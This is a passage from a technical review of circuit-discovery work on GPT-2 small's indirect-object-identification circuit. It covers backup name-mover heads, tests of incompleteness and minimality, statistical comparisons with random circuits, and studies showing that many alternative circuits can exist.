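The combined circuits were no more faithful than those found by noising, so Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as mainly theoretical. A gain in faithfulness was unlikely anyway, because one branch of an OR is enough to reproduce the model's output.

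A dormant backup is harder to find than an ordinary OR gate. In the model that Niels and Iván describe, B₂ is inactive on the normal prompt because B₁ suppresses it. Denoising would restore that inactive output, which has no effect. To find B₂, a researcher has to switch B₁ off and see what changes.

### Adding the missing backups

Gong and colleagues propose a method, conditional co-ablation, that does this systematically. They removed each of GPT-2 small's other 141 heads twice, once with the name movers on and once with them off, and measured how much the output changed each time. They then ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. A randomly chosen backup from the 2022 list outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best of the standard methods they tried for scoring each head's importance in the intact model reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely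 their activity in the intact model tracked that of the name movers reached 93%, so the backups can be detected even before the knockout.

They next added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups and measured its incompleteness. Writing N for the three name movers, their measure is

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M \ N)] − [F(C) − F(C \ N)]|.

Each bracket is the drop in performance from removing the name movers. If the model's performance dropped by 0.3 and the circuit's by 0.8, D would be 0.5. Because D compares drops instead of performance levels, it doesn't penalise a circuit whose performance differs from the model's by a constant amount, which answers one of Niels and Iván's objections.

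| Circuit | Incompleteness D |
|---|---|
| Without added backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit from 2022 | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads whose effect was largest after the knockout | 0.18 |

The eight heads chosen by co-ablation halve the gap and slightly outperform the documented backups. Only four of them are on the 2022 list, so that list was probably too short. Gong and colleagues also searched for dormant name movers without knocking anything out. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally contribute little, and found three of the documented backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6. As a group, these five heads became more active when the name movers were off and helped to sustain the answer.

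The lowest score in the table comes from a simpler ranking of heads by effect size after the knockout, but only one of the top eight heads in that ranking is a documented backup. This is a reason for caution, because a circuit can evidently match the model's response to one knockout without containing the heads that normally produce that response.

Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison. They removed the name movers together with each chosen set of eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were off by an average of 0.99 for the co-ablation heads, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the heads with the largest effect. Co-ablation did better than chance on this measure, but not by a wide margin.

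D also covers only one choice of K, the three name movers, and a researcher has to know in advance which heads to remove. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 with mixed sets of heads. An improvement from 0.47 to 0.24 on the name mover knockout does not show whether the added heads would also narrow those gaps.

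## Minimality: does every part of the circuit matter?

Adding heads to a circuit can make it more complete, but a circuit that includes all of GPT-2 small explains nothing, even though it is perfectly faithful and complete. Wang and colleagues therefore also required a circuit to be minimal, meaning that every head in it makes a difference to the task.

### Scoring each head

A circuit C is minimal if, for every head v in it, there is some set K of the circuit's other heads for which the minimality score

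|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. To calculate it, we remove K from the circuit, then remove v as well, and see how much the second step changes the average logit difference. (The formula in the paper's main text is garbled, but the caption of the figure that shows the scores has it right.)

The definition needs K because two heads can do the same job. Removing either one alone then changes little, so each looks unnecessary unless the other has already been removed. In the OR example, a part of C₁ matters only after C₂ is removed. The team chose K separately for each head. Using the rest of the head's class as K was usually enough, but some heads needed a more careful choice.

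| Head v | Removed first (K) | F before removing v | F after removing v | Score as a share of F(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate token head | 0.10 and 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 9.9, name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | All other name movers and the negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 0.1 has the highest score of the 26, and 9.0 shares the lowest with another backup, 11.9. The 2.62 for F(C), which conflicts with the 3.10 in the main text, comes from the row for 9.9, where K is empty. If this experiment used different prompts, F(M) may also have differed from the 3.56 used to calculate the percentages, which would then shift slightly.

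Every head scored at least 1%, and Wang and colleagues concluded that they had not interpreted any irrelevant heads, although some contributed little. That conclusion is too strong for the lowest-scoring heads. Before they removed head 9.0, the circuit's logit difference had already fallen to an eighth of the model's. Removing 9.0 lowered it by a further 0.04, and the table gives no margins of error.

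The threshold is also easy to reach. For each head, K can be any subset of the other 25, which gives about 33 million choices, and the head needs a high enough score for only one of them. A head that slightly influences the others will probably score 1% for some K. To judge whether 1% is a lot, we would need to know how heads from outside the circuit score when they are added to it and given the same search for a favourable K. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

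Five heads score below 5%, and all of them are backup name movers. According to the paper's appendix, the exact choice of backups hardly affects the circuit's behaviour. The minimality result is much more convincing for the duplicate token, S-inhibition and previous token heads, most of which score well above 10%.

### Parts that cancel out

A circuit can pass the minimality test and still contain a group of parts that together do nothing. Niels and Iván show this with a three-node model. Node A does the whole task, and two constant nodes, −1 and +1, cancel out. Removing any one of the three lowers F from 1 to 0, so the circuit {A, −1, +1} counts as minimal. It is also faithful and complete. But removing both constants together leaves F at 1, and {A} passes all three tests too.

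The formula misses the useless pair because it always compares two circuits that differ by a single node. Choosing a different K doesn't help. If K is the +1 node, removing the −1 node raises F from 0 to 1, and the score ignores the direction of the change, so this counts as evidence that the −1 node matters. Niels and Iván argue that researchers should score every subset of nodes instead of each node individually. This would catch the pair, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to score.

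The example assumes zero ablation. Under the mean ablation used for the IOI circuit, knocking out a constant node replaces its output with the same constant. This has no effect, so the test would correctly show that both nodes are unnecessary. Two unnecessary heads could still pass the test if their outputs cancelled on IOI prompts but had different averages on ABC prompts, because knocking out one would leave the other uncancelled.

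The IOI scores contain a milder version of the problem. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 removed, also removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The head gets a score of 6% although the circuit did better without it. Removing only the negative name mover 10.7 raised the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 3.27, which is closer to the model's 3.56. By these figures, the 25-head circuit without 10.7 would be more faithful than the published one, and the minimality test can't detect this.

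Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely we divide the network. If we treat the two constants as one node, O, then removing O changes nothing, so {A, O} is not minimal. Splitting O into its two halves makes the same circuit minimal. Niels and Iván find this perverse, since a finer division ought to reveal more unnecessary parts, not hide them. But if we then add a node that sums the two constants before passing them on, removing it cuts off both at once, so the circuit is again not minimal. Similarly, a circuit that is minimal when divided into attention heads may not be minimal when divided into connections.

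### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues tested connections and made the comparison that the 2022 scores lack. They designed five statistical tests of whether a circuit is good and applied them to six published circuits, including this one.

| Test | A circuit passes if | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It has a higher logit difference than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Fails (24%) |
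| Independence | The rest of the network's performance is unrelated to the model's | Fails (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Every edge matters more than most edges added at random | Fails |
| Sufficiency | It is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits | Passes |
| Partial necessity | Removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits | Passes |

The first three are strict tests of an ideal circuit. A circuit passes them unless the evidence against it is significant at the 5% level. It passes the last two only if the evidence shows that it is better than chance.

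Shi and colleagues tested independence by removing the circuit and running the rest of the network. If the circuit performs all of the task's computation, the remaining network's logit difference on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's. They measured how strongly the two were related, then shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts to see how often chance produced a relationship that strong. This happened about 1% of the time, so some information about the task remains outside the circuit, though the test doesn't show how much.

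Their minimality test works as follows:

1. Cut one edge of the circuit, measure how much the logit difference changes on each prompt, and average the sizes of these changes.
2. Add a random path from the model's input to its output, cut one of the newly added edges, and measure the effect in the same way.
3. Repeat the second step for 10,000 random edges to learn how much a presumably useless edge matters.
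4. Call an edge of the circuit unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed those of 90% of the random edges, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing many edges.

A circuit fails the minimality test if even one of its edges is unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues also measured how many edges could be removed. They cut the IOI circuit's edges one after another, starting with those that mattered least, and could remove about 20% with little loss of faithfulness. They could remove about 50% from another GPT-2 small circuit, which compares years. After the first cuts, the IOI circuit's faithfulness did not decline steadily. They link this to features such as the negative name movers.

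This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because a head has many incoming and outgoing edges and can lose some of them while remaining necessary. Shi and colleagues also tested each edge with the rest of the circuit intact, which amounts to keeping K empty, so an edge that duplicates another can look useless. But the cumulative cuts show that the circuit, drawn as a set of edges, contains more edges than it needs to reproduce the model's behaviour.

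The caption of their results table has the verdicts backwards. It defines a tick as rejecting the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test starts from. But in the strict tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so rejecting it means the circuit failed. The text and appendix make clear that the IOI circuit failed all three strict tests, although the caption, read literally, implies that it passed them.

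The sufficiency test compared the IOI circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding paths until it reached a chosen size. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because losing a random tenth of the edges will probably break some connection that the task needs. Still, the result shows that the published circuit is not an arbitrary selection.

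The partial necessity result is harder to interpret. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, but it also did more damage than removing the entire model. Their use of resample ablation may explain this. Replacing every activation with one from a prompt with other names gives the model no basis for preferring either original name, but replacing only the circuit's activations may leave the remaining connections favouring the wrong one. Under zero ablation, removing the circuit no longer did more damage than removing the entire model, and they concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

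### Can there be several minimal circuits?

A minimal circuit may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in the field, gives the example of a model that computes OR. Nodes A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model perfectly. {A} and {B} are the smallest, and simplicity gives no reason to choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

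More experiments can distinguish these circuits. Suppose the input is 0 and we force A to 1. The model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} leaves out A, so it outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the model under every such intervention. The 2022 criteria also lead to {A, B}, because {A} and {B} are incomplete and {A, B} counts as minimal. Many later researchers use "minimal" differently, to mean "as small as possible".

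Real networks offer far more alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, each could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

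These counts probably overstate the problem for the IOI circuit. A circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs when run alone, which tests only faithfulness, and some of the 85 may be larger versions of others. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four tasks at once, and a language model learns many more. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

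Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 itself. They used an optimiser to find a small set of edges that performs IOI, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the model's total, and share only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Repeating the process gave 20 good circuits with less and less in common. The researchers conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid mechanism among many, and that the alternatives, unlike backup heads, can be active without a knockout.

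The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the two were independent routes to the answer, as in an OR, the second should have kept the model working. Either the few shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the optimiser can extract the second circuit from GPT-2, but GPT-2 doesn't necessarily use it.

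Their smallest circuit raises the same doubt. It has three edges, and they could still find other good circuits after excluding any one of those edges from the search. A path of three edges passes through at most two components. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe needs at least three heads in a row (a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover), and so at least four edges. The three-edge circuit must therefore reach the right name some other way. The standard it has to meet is also looser, because accuracy measures only whether the logit difference is positive, not whether it matches the model's.

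### When no single head matters

For some tasks, the search for a small set of necessary heads may fail. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. In their account, about 90 "reader" heads find the examples that resemble the new sentence and copy their labels, while about two dozen "brake" heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

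Researchers later applied all three of the 2022 criteria. In Qwen3-4B, they kept 79 heads at the position where the model answers and replaced the output of the others there. This preserved 50% to 60% of the model's preference for the right label, measured in essentially the same way as the logit difference. A circuit of 189 heads outperformed the full model. For completeness, they checked that groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts had the same effect on new prompts, which is a different test from the original.

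Gao and Gao describe minimality as the point where their account departs from a sparse circuit. Removing 20 readers together lowered the score by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Removing the most important reader alone lowered the score by only 0.09. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a typical difference of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and amplified the other three, they recovered only part of the loss, so the readers are not simply copies of one another.

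They point out that the 2022 criterion is weaker than theirs, because it allows them to remove other heads first, and that they did not run that version. Many of the readers might well pass it, since at the 1% threshold Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit, a reader would have to change the score by only about 0.01.
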